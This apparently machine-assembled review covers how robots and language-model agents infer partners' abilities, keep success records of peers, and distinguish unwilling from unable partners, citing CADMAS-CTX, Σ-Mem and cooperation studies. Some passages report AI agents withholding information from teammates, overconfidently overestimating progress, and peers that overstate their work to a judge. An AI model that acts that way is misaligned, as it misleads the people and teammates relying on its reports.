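CE-CM relies on partners knowing what they can and cannot do. In the simulations, the partner knew its own capabilities and the robot's, planned accordingly and overruled the robot whenever their plans conflicted. The human participants were given a list of forbidden actions. A person with a stiff shoulder has no such list and may find out what they can lift only by trying. Artificial partners can also misjudge themselves. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight multimodal models acting in simulated indoor scenes often overestimated their progress and were overconfident.

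The storeroom example shows how much the robot depends on its colleague's corrections. After the first task, the robot wrongly believed that its colleague could not climb, and it planned to fetch the light box itself. If the colleague had let it, the record would show the robot on the ladder, and only vectors without climbing would fit. The robot's belief that its colleague could climb would then fall from 33% to 14% because of evidence produced by its own mistake. A polite or inattentive partner could leave the robot with this false belief indefinitely.

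### Does the partner plan well?

CE-CM assumes that the partner follows the best plan available to it. CE-CM-Div assumes only that the partner follows one of several reasonable plans, but it doesn't distinguish plans people often choose from those they rarely choose.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, tried a different model of the partner, in tasks where two robots carry an object together. One robot has a hidden physical limit, such as a joint that moves slowly. A helper watches it work with another robot, then takes that robot's place on a new task with obstacles in the way. Ye and colleagues assume that the robots are boundedly rational, meaning that they usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

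P(action) ∝ exp(expected value of the action / temperature)

The partner is assumed to choose the best action almost always when the temperature is low, and less reliably as it rises. The helper scores each possible limit on the partner's abilities by how probable it makes all the observed actions, so a slightly clumsy demonstration lowers the true limit's score a little without ruling it out.

The score covers the actions of both robots. If the limited robot never turns its wrist, the helper cannot tell whether the wrist is stuck or the task did not require turning it. But if the other robot takes an awkward path to compensate, a stuck wrist becomes more likely. For two robot arms on fixed bases, using both robots' actions cut the error after eight demonstrations from 0.043 to 0.019. In the simplest setting, where two agents carried a rod on a flat surface, it helped mainly when the helper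 had seen only one or two demonstrations.

Ye and colleagues used CE-CM-Div as their main comparison:

| Setting | Method | Error after 1 demonstration | Error after 8 | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod on a flat surface | CE-CM-Div | 0.304 | 0.302 | 55.6% |
| | Ye and colleagues | 0.058 | 0.002 | 92.6% |
| Arms on fixed bases | CE-CM-Div | 0.074 | 0.074 | 44.4% |
| | Ye and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.019 | 85.2% |
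| Arms on mobile bases | CE-CM-Div | 0.306 | 0.250 | 37.0% |
| | Ye and colleagues | 0.190 | 0.009 | 63.0% |

More demonstrations barely helped CE-CM-Div. With the fixed arms, its error stayed at 0.074, the same as a method that reports no limits at all would get, because the three test partners had one, one and two of 18 possible limits. A helper that knew the true limits succeeded in 96.3%, 88.9% and 70.4% of trials in the three settings, so the new method came close to the best the planner could do.

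The comparison puts CE-CM-Div at a disadvantage, however. Tisnikar and colleagues designed it for yes-or-no abilities and whole actions such as "pick up the plate", and Ye and colleagues had to adapt it to continuous movements. It was also given only the states the robots passed through, not their actions. An earlier method from Tisnikar's group, with code in Sensible-Robots' *learning-joint-limits*, estimates joint limits, but from an agent acting alone, and it was not included in the comparison. The demonstrations were also generated with the same model of behaviour that the new method uses to interpret them. The helper's assumption about how its partner chooses actions was therefore correct by design, which it would not be with a person.

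### A dislike recorded as an inability

Both methods also assume that the robot knows the goal and that its partner shares it. The robot must know which actions each agent prefers as well as the desired final result, such as a tidy room. In TidyUP, the robot knows these preferences because the researchers specified them as action costs. Carrying a plate or bowl has a cost of 4 for the robot and 1 for the person, so a good plan gives the dishes to the person whenever possible.

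When the robot doesn't know about a preference, it can explain the behaviour only in terms of capabilities. Suppose the colleague in the storeroom can do all three jobs but hates heavy boxes. In the first task, they leave the box to the robot and take the trolley, and in the second they climb the ladder. The robot has the same records as before, so it reaches the same conclusions. It rejects the true vector, 111, after the first task, because that vector predicts the colleague will shelve the heavy box. Its belief that the colleague can lift ends at 43%, and it lists them as unable to lift.

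In TidyUP, the mistake could affect other objects too. The vector has an entry for picking things up in the study but none specifically for picking up dirty dishes. A person who leaves the dishes in the study out of distaste would seem unable to pick up anything there or to enter the room. The robot would then also stop leaving the blanket for that person to pick up.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that methods for inferring constraints take the goal as given because different combinations of goals and constraints can account for the same behaviour. They also show why the right explanation matters when the task changes. In their example, an agent can take a short route worth 10 points or a longer one worth 9, and it always takes the longer one. The short route may be closed to it, or it may dislike something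 along that route enough to take 1.5 points off its value. If the longer route is worth only 8 points in a new task, an agent with the dislike will switch to the short route, which is still worth 8.5 to it, while an agent that cannot use the short route will stay on the longer one.

The same goes for the colleague who hates heavy boxes. If a van is about to leave and the robot is at the other end of the building, the colleague will probably lift the box anyway. But the robot plans as if this were impossible, so it hurries back to lift the box itself. The colleague is also unlikely to correct the list, since it spares them a job they dislike.

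If one of CE-CM-Div's plans for 111 has the robot shelving the heavy box, then 111 passes the first task after all. Vectors with and without lifting then fit equally well, so the robot's belief about lifting stays where it started. In TidyUP, each capability starts with an 80% chance of being present, so the robot would go on believing that this colleague can lift. It would believe the same of a colleague with a bad back who left the same boxes.

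## Choosing colleagues by their record of success

CE-CM treats a capability as something a partner either has or lacks. That rarely suits language-model agents, which may fix one bug and then fail on a similar one. Researchers who put such agents into teams often track each agent's success rate and use it to decide who gets a task or whose answer to read. This takes much less work than simulating the agent, because the system only has to count successes and failures.

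### A separate record for each kind of task

The approach comes from older research on trust between software agents with different owners. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combined four sources of information about an agent: direct experience, its role, reports from witnesses, and references it could supply from third parties. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) calculated trust as a probability based on past interactions. When an agent had too little direct experience, it used other agents' reports and allowed for the chance that they were inaccurate.

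*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) adapts this idea to language models and argues that a single score per peer is too coarse. On 200 programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the easy ones and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.5%. On the hard ones, GPT-4o solved 38.0% and Claude solved 56.5%. An agent that knew only their overall rates would underestimate Claude's advantage on hard problems.

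CADMAS-CTX therefore keeps a separate record for each combination of peer, skill and kind of task. It sorts tasks by difficulty, by whether they stand alone ("isolated") or depend on other steps ("chained"), and by whether they need tools. Each record is a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a success rate with two numbers, α for successes and β for failures. Both start from the peer's own estimate of its success rate, c, which has a weight of κ:

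α = κc, β = κ(1 − c)

After each task, a judge marks the result as a success or a failure, and the agent adds 1 to α or β. The agent then ranks its peers by a score that penalises thin evidence:

score = mean − 0.5 × standard deviation

The mean is α/(α + β), and the standard deviation generally shrinks as results accumulate. The agent hands over a task only if a peer's score exceeds its own by more than 0.05.

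Suppose a peer estimates its success rate at 0.8, and the estimate has a weight of 2. The peer then succeeds at three isolated tasks and one chained task, and fails at four chained tasks.

| Record | α | β | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report only | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Isolated tasks | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Chained tasks | 2.6 | 4.4 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| All tasks pooled | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

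The pooled record is misleading for both kinds of task. If the delegating agent's own score is 0.6 for isolated tasks and 0.4 for chained ones, the separate records correctly lead it to hand over the isolated tasks and keep the chained ones, while the pooled score of 0.49 would lead it to do the opposite.

The self-report counts for only as much as two observed tasks, so a false one soon loses influence. Before any results come in, however, the penalty does little to protect against exaggeration. A peer that claims 0.99 starts with a score of 0.96, because a Beta distribution with a mean so close to 1 has a small standard deviation. One failure lowers the score to 0.54. An exaggerator like those in Prakash's simulation would therefore be chosen for its first task of each kind and lose its lead as soon as it failed.

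### Results on questions and software repairs

Qiao tested the method on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require skills such as searching the web and running code. The team had three GPT-4o agents: a search specialist, a coding specialist and a generalist. It answered 44.2% of the questions correctly with CADMAS-CTX and 38.1% when each peer had one record per skill. AutoGen, a system in which agents talk in a group chat, scored 35.4% and used more than three times as many model calls. On the easiest questions, CADMAS-CTX scored almost the same as the single-record version (48.5% against 48.2%), but on the hardest it raised accuracy from 5.1% to 18.0%.

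These GAIA figures call for some caution. The paper's counts of questions at each difficulty level must be wrong, because combined with its accuracies they imply a score above 100% on the middle level. The system also received each question's difficulty from the benchmark's labels, which an agent in practical use would not have.

The other test, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 real problems from software projects. Two Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents shared the work, one set up for quick local edits and the other for searching a whole project. CADMAS-CTX resolved 31.4% of the problems, compared with 22.3% for one record per skill. Most of the gain again came from the harder, chained problems, where success rose from 8.4% to 24.8% because the system stopped sending them to the quick editor based on its success with isolated ones. Separate records without the penalty for limited evidence reached 26.5%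 overall, so the separate records and the penalty each contributed about half of the improvement.

The benefit depends on sorting tasks correctly. Simple text rules labelled 85% of a sample of the software problems correctly. When Qiao lowered the accuracy of the labels to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two categories, the success rate fell to 21.8%, slightly below that of the pooled record. Using 12 categories instead of three lowered accuracy on GAIA to 39.5%, because each record then contained fewer results.

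Both models are from 2024 and far weaker than current ones, so the success rates are out of date. Current models' performance may also vary less between kinds of task, in which case keeping a separate record for each kind would help less. With the newer models in DecisionBench, choosing better peers hardly improved the finished work.

### Comparing new questions with old ones

CADMAS-CTX needs people to choose the categories in advance. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, avoid this by measuring how similar a new question is to earlier ones. In their system, a central model chooses among answers from several peers. The system converts each question x into a direction φ(x), a list of numbers scaled to length 1, so that similar questions have similar directions. For each peer, it also keeps a competence matrix M, a square table of numbers that starts at zero. After each question, it updates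 the table:

M ← γM + ηcφ(x)φ(x)ᵀ

Here c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The decay factor γ is below 1, so older results fade, and η sets the size of each update. The peer's score for a new question is

score = φ(x)ᵀMφ(x)

This amounts to a weighted sum of the peer's past results. Each right answer counts as +η and each wrong one as −η, and its weight is the squared similarity between the past question and the new one, multiplied by a discount for the result's age.

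Suppose γ is 0.9 and η is 1, and a peer gets a maths question right and then a history question wrong. A new maths question has a similarity of 0.9 to the old maths question and 0.2 to the history question, so the peer scores 0.9 × 0.9² − 0.2² = 0.69. For a new history question with these similarities reversed, the peer scores 0.9 × 0.2² − 0.9² = −0.77. The system has learned to favour this peer for maths without anyone defining maths as a category.

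No single result can change a score by more than η, so one lucky answer cannot outweigh a long record. But the score has no measure of uncertainty like the standard deviation in CADMAS-CTX. A score near zero can mean the peer has never faced such questions, or that its successes and failures have cancelled out.

### Peers that fail together

A central model that cannot check answers itself may accept the answer most of its peers give. How reliable that answer is depends on whether the peers make mistakes independently. Suppose two peers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right in 84% of cases. If they always succeed and fail together, perhaps because they learned from the same data, an answer they agree on is right only 70% of the time, the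 same as an answer from one peer alone.

Σ-Mem keeps another matrix, G, for these relationships. After each question, it takes every peer's result (+1 or −1), subtracts the group's average and multiplies the remainders for each pair. If A and B are wrong and C is right, the remainders are −0.67, −0.67 and 1.33. The link between A and B then rises in proportion to 0.44, and each of their links with C falls in proportion to 0.89. If all three are wrong, every remainder is zero and Σ-Mem adds nothing to G. G therefore cannot record mistakes that the whole team shares, which produce the most convincing agreement.

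The system makes its estimates for two linked peers, A and B, move together rather than counting the pair as one vote. Doubt about A's answer therefore also lowers its trust in B. When the central model judges both answers convincing, the link raises its trust in both, even though they may agree because of a shared error.

### What Σ-Mem improves

Feng and colleagues trained the system on 2,963 tasks in maths, coding and answering questions from documents. They then tested whether it could adapt when a reliable peer became unreliable. For each of nine sets of questions, they identified the best of three small models. They took a chosen share of the questions that this model had answered correctly and at least one other had not, and swapped its answer with a wrong one. The names stayed the same, so the system had to learn which name to trust.

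With 90% of these answers swapped, Σ-Mem raised the accuracy of the weakest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 46.2% to 71.1%, and that of the strongest, Qwen3.5-9B, from 71.0% to 77.0%. With half of them swapped, however, four of the five central models were two to four percentage points less accurate with the memory than without it. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory accurately recorded evidence that was ambiguous by design. Even so, the system had no way to detect that a central model would do better to ignore that evidence.

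A much simpler record, with a single Beta record per peer and the same weight for every subject, sometimes did about as well. With 90% of the answers swapped, one peer was clearly the best overall, and the simple record reached 75.2%, more than Σ-Mem achieved with three of the five central models. With no swaps, different peers were best at different subjects, and the simple record reached only 51.4%, compared with 63.9 to 72.8% for Σ-Mem. That gap probably overstates the value of tracking subjects, because the simple record did worse than always choosing the best single peer, which would have scored 55.7%. Its decay factor of 0.9 made it rely almost entirely on the last ten or twenty tasks.

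On six benchmarks outside its training subjects, the system reached about 61% overall when it weighted each peer's vote by that peer's score, compared with 59.1% for a plain majority vote. With the smallest central model, nearly all of this gain came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems on which one peer scored 28.7% and the other two scored 10.7% and 12.8%. The two voting methods were about equal on the other five benchmarks. A record of past success is most useful when a minority of the team is clearly better than the rest.

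### Leaving the choice to the language model

In both systems, a formula turns the record into a score. A simpler design would show the record to a language model and let it choose. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, using two peers that answered arithmetic questions correctly 60% and 50% of the time. An agent delegated 50 questions, one at a time, and saw each peer's results so far before every choice. In 30 runs for each model, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one peer, sometimes the worse one, within the first few rounds and stay with it.

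Training may help with this. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently improved models' use of their peers' answers when the models could also see the peers' history. The test was easy, since one peer was always right and the other always wrong.

Newer models also do better in some settings. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The scenarios specified the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

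A common mistake was paying for tests that cost more than they were worth. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test a partner first, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models spent 0.30 on a test that would reduce the expected loss by only 0.046. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence, some errors disappeared but new ones appeared, so a model can have accurate information about its partner and still use it poorly.

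Choi and colleagues leave the choice to an algorithm, MACE, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each peer's expected reward. CADMAS-CTX subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead. The bonus encourages an agent to try peers it knows little about, at the risk of wasting a task. The penalty avoids that risk, but the agent may never revise a bad first impression. In the worked example, the peer scores 0.29 on chained tasks, so the agent does those tasks itself and never finds out whether the peer has improved. The penalty worked perfectly in one of Qiao's simulations, but the untested specialists there were in fact worse than the generalist, with success rates of 35% and 40%.

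### A controlled test of remembering peers

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether an agent benefits from remembering its peers from one set of tasks to the next, which none of the results above shows. It uses PeerMem, a version of MACE that saves what it has learned about each peer and reloads it later.

Six copies of the same language model answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two passages. Two agents each received one of the relevant passages, and the other four each received an irrelevant one. The agents did not know who held what. Each gave a first answer and then revised it over three rounds. In each round, the agent chose to read one peer's latest answer or reread its own before revising. After each revision, the system compared the new answer with the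 correct one and updated the agent's record of the peer it had consulted.

In each run, the same two agents held the evidence for all 80 questions. Agents built their records over the first 40, and the researchers then compared three ways of starting the other 40. Cold agents began with no records, warm agents kept theirs, and shuffled agents had records attached to the wrong peers. All of them continued to learn. The researchers did 12 runs for each of two models, changing which agents held the evidence from run to run, and compared the conditions within each run.

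The table shows the differences between warm and cold agents, with 95% intervals in brackets. Selection regret is how far the chosen peers' average reward fell short of the reward from the peer that looked best in hindsight. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Warm minus cold | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection regret, as % of cold | −7.4 (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0 (−11.5 to −0.5) |
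| Choices of another agent with evidence, percentage points | +4.9 (+0.8 to +9.0) | +4.1 (+1.8 to +6.4) |
| Final answer score, points | −1.3 (−3.2 to +0.6) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |

Warm agents chose better peers, but Chu and colleagues detected no gain in the final answers. The intervals are consistent with an improvement of at most about one point. Warm agents' answers were also not detectably better than those of shuffled agents, with differences of +0.03 points for Qwen (−1.8 to +1.9) and +0.7 for Gemma (−0.1 to +1.6). However, the shuffling was only partial, because about a third of the records learned about agents with evidence were still attached to an agent with evidence afterwards.

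One reason for the small effect is that cold agents soon caught up. Each had 120 choices to learn about six candidates. With Gemma, warm agents initially chose evidence holders (including themselves) 9.6 percentage points more often than cold agents, but the gap fell to 2.2 points in the last 20 questions. With Qwen, the gap stayed at four to five points.

### From a better peer to a better answer

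Chu and colleagues also looked at what the agents did after reading a peer's answer. Among Qwen agents, the peer's answer was better than the reader's own in only 20.9% of warm consultations and 18.7% of cold ones. When the two answers differed, warm agents adopted the peer's answer 25.6% of the time and cold agents 27.4%. Answers improved by about the same amount on average after a consultation, 2.1 points for warm agents and 2.4 for cold ones. With Gemma, consultation made answers very slightly worse on average in both conditions.

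Many answers were only a few words long, and agents could not see one another's reasons or passages. One Qwen agent correctly answered that a company had its headquarters in Mumbai, then changed its answer to "Unknown" after reading that answer from a peer without the relevant passage. In another case, an agent without evidence replaced "North Sea" with the correct "Yellowcraig" after consulting a peer that had the evidence.

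The agent could not use the peer's record to tell these cases apart, because the record affected only the choice of peer. The instructions for revising an answer included the peer's name and answer but not its past success rate. A person deciding whether to follow a colleague's advice usually remembers how good that colleague's advice has been, but these agents had to judge each answer without that information.

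The experiment may also have been too small to detect a realistic benefit. A cold Qwen agent without evidence gained 5.5 points on average from reading an evidence holder's answer, and 0.5 from reading the answer of another agent without evidence. If warm agents chose the evidence holder 4.9 percentage points more often, they would gain about 0.25 points per round, or roughly 0.7 over three rounds, but the interval for Qwen's final score is almost four points wide. Choosing the right peer would probably help more if messages were richer or if agents could see the records while they revised.

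### Records that go out of date

A saved record is useful only while the peer stays much the same. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt pointed out in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, the later journal version of FIRE, that existing trust models performed worse when their environment changed unexpectedly.

Chu and colleagues tested such a change with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. After the first 40 questions, they gave the relevant passages to two agents that had held irrelevant ones. Warm agents then scored 1.5 points lower than cold agents (−2.8 to −0.2). When the roles stayed the same, the difference was −0.1 points (−1.9 to +1.7). The researchers had chosen in advance to compare these two differences, and the gap between them was −1.4 points (−3.5 to +0.7). Because this interval includes zero, the study does not establish that the change of roles made memory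 harmful, although the warm agents' lower scores after the change suggest that old records did harm.

Warm agents chose the former evidence holders about as often as cold agents did, but they reread their own answers 5.0 percentage points more often (3.2 to 6.8). The change also took evidence away from some of the readers, so it affected both what an agent knew and what its peers could tell it.

CADMAS-CTX gives old and new results the same weight, so a long record is slow to change. Suppose a peer has succeeded at 90 of 100 tasks, and its true success rate then falls to 20%. If the agent keeps giving it tasks, the peer's recorded success rate will stay above 60% for about 75 more tasks. In a simulation with a similar drop, Qiao found that CADMAS-CTX sent 4.2% of tasks to the wrong agent, compared with 18.5% for a central coordinator. But the coordinator was at a disadvantage because it updated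 its records only once every 20 tasks. Qiao suggests that a later version could gradually discount old results.

Σ-Mem already does this, but its decay applies after every question, whatever the subject. With a decay factor of 0.9, a result loses 88% of its weight after 20 further questions. If a team spends those 20 questions on maths, its earlier coding results will lose most of their weight, even though the agents' coding abilities haven't changed.

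### A directory of who is good at what

People who work together for a long time learn whom to ask about what, which psychologists call transactive memory. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this in LLMA-Mem, a memory system for teams of language-model agents. Each agent's profile lists its specialities, estimated proficiency at each type of task, history with other agents and overall success rate. The system also records which combinations of agents suit each type of task.

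LLMA-Mem has two further stores, one for past tasks and one for procedures drawn from several successful tasks. A procedure can also include expectations about partners. In one example, an agent's notes on software projects say that Agent1 creates the first version of the program, then Agent2 contacts Agent1 to agree on the structure and adds the missing functions. The system had recorded 24 successes and 22 failures for this procedure. Other systems keep free-text notes about individual peers.

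Wu and colleagues tested four models on coding, research and database tasks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the running average of the team's scores was 0.3 to 5.9 points out of 100 higher with LLMA-Mem than without memory. When they tested parts of the system separately, they varied only how the agents shared their memories and how often the system turned past tasks into procedures, so the results don't isolate the directory's effect. In the coding test, the team averaged 49.4 with private memories, 48.6 with a shared store and 46.9 with a mixture of the two.

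It is therefore unclear whether knowing who is good at what contributed to the gains. The paper describes the directory as an aid to planning and forming teams, but its published prompts include only past tasks, procedures and general descriptions of the other agents. The overall success rates may not distinguish much between teammates either. The benchmark scores the team's work as a whole, so agents that always work together would have the same success rates.

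### Who decides what counts as success?

All these methods need someone or something outside the team to judge its work. CADMAS-CTX relies on a judge after every task, and PeerMem compares every revised answer with the correct one. Σ-Mem requires feedback on whether each peer was right, including peers whose answers it did not use. Accuracy rose as Feng and colleagues increased the share of questions whose results they revealed from 5% to 100%.

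Such feedback is easy to get for some tasks. A program can be run against tests, for example, although tests can miss faults. A research summary or a business plan may have no answer key, and a correct verdict may arrive months later or never. Another language model can act as the judge, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for LLMA-Mem, but its errors then become part of every peer's record. If the judge reads only a peer's own report, peers that overstate what they have done will also get better records.

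Even perfect feedback would not reveal what a peer was trying to do. Teacy and colleagues were concerned with self-interested agents that might accept a task and then betray the trust placed in them, but a betrayal and an honest failure lower a success rate equally. Some newer methods add a rating of the peer's goodwill, but the records described here contain only results. Suppose a coding agent leaves a bug in the payment system unfixed because its user has told it not to touch those files. CADMAS-CTX would add 1 to β, just as if the agent had tried to fix the bug and failed. After a few such cases, the team would stop sending it similar bugs from anywhere in the program, including those it was able and willing to fix.

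## Telling an unwilling partner from an unable one

If a coding agent leaves a payment bug unfixed, its success rate cannot show whether it was unwilling or unable to fix it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists telling mistakes from intentional deviations as a challenge for agents that work with people. How well an agent can tell an unwilling partner from an unable one depends on what it can observe.

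### Why more failures don't help

Suppose an agent passes bugs to a partner and considers three explanations for what comes back. It starts with a 60% probability that the partner is willing and able to fix such bugs, 20% that it is willing but unable, and 20% that it is able but unwilling. A willing and able partner leaves a bug unfixed 10% of the time. An unable partner does so 90% of the time, and so does an unwilling one. If one bug after another comes back unfixed, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

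| Bugs left unfixed | Willing and able | Unable | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The agent soon knows that something is wrong, but "unable" and "unwilling" stay exactly level, and would still be level after a hundred failures.

Suppose the agent can also see whether the partner tries, for example from a log of the files it edits. An unable partner tries 95% of the time and an unwilling one 10%. If the log shows that the partner has started on the next bug, "unable" becomes 9.5 times as likely as "unwilling", even before the agent knows the result. If the log shows no attempt, "unwilling" becomes 18 times as likely as "unable" (0.90 divided by 0.05).

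Results also become informative once the agent can match them to attempts. Suppose an able partner succeeds in nine attempts out of ten and an unable one in one out of ten. These rates agree with the failure rates above to within about a percentage point. An unable partner will then make a failed attempt 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.9), and an unwilling but able one only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). These figures assume that an unwilling partner doesn't pretend to try, for example by opening the right files but changing nothing useful.

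### Watching the attempt

Primate researchers have used the same idea. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment by Call and colleagues in which a person repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee through a glass panel, but on some trials did not. Sometimes the person was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. Each of these acts had two "unable" counterparts with similar movements, such as accidentally dropping the food on the way. The chimpanzee got no food in either case, so it could distinguish unwilling from unable only by how the person acted.

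Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, ran a version with Tonkean macaques in which a physical barrier stopped the "unable" person from handing over food. After learning of errors in their statistics, they reported new results in *Correction* (2019). The macaques tried to grab the food more often when the person was unwilling, and begged more when the person was unable or distracted. They may have been responding to the person's movements without attributing any intention.

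With software agents, researchers can also take over part of the job and see whether the problem goes away. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a language model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. A public directory showed which agents held each piece. Agents could ask for and send information without penalty, senders kept a copy of whatever they sent, and all agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything requested completed about 204 tasks.

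A group of agents can fall short of this because they withhold information or because they fail to ask for it or to submit finished work. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating the requests in one condition and the replies in another. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of the program's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
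| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it did almost perfectly when it automatically received what it asked for, but it sent little to others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking or submitting. GPT-4.1-mini had both problems.

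The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated, so it seems willing. Automating the requests cut its output by two thirds, so automation may have altered the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure, for instance by flooding the agents with messages.

A model's private reasoning can also help show whether it is unwilling or unable to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of o3's recorded thoughts and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's. But one o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could "retain what I need", although senders always kept a copy of what they sent. That agent may have misunderstood the rules, in which case explaining them would help more than offering an incentive.

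The remedies only partly matched the diagnosed causes. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth 10% of a task, raised o3's output by 190.7%, while step-by-step instructions raised it by 82.6%. But GPT-5-mini, which also withheld information, gained more from instructions (99.3%) than from the bonus (74.5%). So a remedy's success doesn't reliably show what caused the problem. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of how willing current models are to share.

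### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

An agent can learn from a partner's attempt only if it assumes something about who makes attempts, such as that a partner who wants to help will usually try. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

They start from a person's policy, π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. They then look for two hidden parts that together produce it. The reward function, R, describes what the person wants. The planner, p, is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, shortcuts and mistakes. A pair of the two fits the person if

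p(R) = π

Most of a language-model partner's capability belongs to its planner, the part that turns goals into actions. If a partner never edits payment files, three combinations of planner and goals fit that behavior. The partner may plan competently and want those files left alone, it may want to fix bugs but plan badly whenever payment code is involved, or it may follow a fixed rule and have no goals.

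Any reward function R can fit a partner's policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Watching the partner for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very short:

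- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's rewards made negative.

Each of these programs consists of a description of π and a few extra lines. Every other pair that fits must also contain a way of producing π, so none can be much shorter.

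If the planner and reward pair (p, R) fits a partner's behavior, then (−p, −R) also fits, where −p treats every reward as its opposite, because the two minus signs cancel. A partner that wants to help and is good at it therefore looks exactly like one that wants to do harm and gets everything backwards. The minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so an agent can't tell the two apart by choosing the simpler explanation. If it picked the wrong one, it would work against everything its partner wants.

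### What can break the tie

To conclude that Occam's razor would favour the absurd pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be clearly longer. This is the weakest step in their argument, and they offer it only as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify every bias a person has, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. But the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself compute what the person wants and how they go wrong, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as the others. That would still not rule out the mirror image.

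Armstrong and Mindermann's own answer is to add assumptions that cannot be learned from observation. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives an example. Observers learned that two people had shared food in a way that risked passing on germs, such as biting from the same burrito. If the two had a formal relationship, observers were more likely to infer that a safer way of sharing would have taken effort, perhaps because the cutlery was far away. They assumed that such sharing is uncomfortable between formal acquaintances, which let them use a single act to estimate both how much the two wanted the food and how much effort the safer way would have taken.

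Methods for artificial agents also rely on assumptions. CE-CM can infer capabilities because Tisnikar and colleagues assume that the partner shares a known goal. Ye and colleagues assume that a robot usually chooses good actions and chooses worse ones less often. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much an assumption like Ye and colleagues' can add when the observed agent is still learning. If an observer knows only that the learner's average performance will approach the best possible, it can work out the learner's favourite action in each situation but nothing more about its preferences. If the learner also chooses better actions with predictably higher probability, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each situation. That estimate will be wrong if the assumption is wrong, and Armstrong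 and Mindermann note that people's mistakes are often systematic, which misleads methods that treat them as random.

Another option is to use different evidence. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong writes that the theorem is relevant but doesn't justify radical scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough for an algorithm to distinguish preferences from biases, and it can then learn from psychology papers and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. A reader commenting on the post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect only one of these.

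*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour labelled with known rewards. The model can then infer rewards even from very poor behaviour, provided the new examples come from the same kind of source. Developers can probably collect such examples more easily for software agents than for people, because they can give an agent a goal and record what it does.

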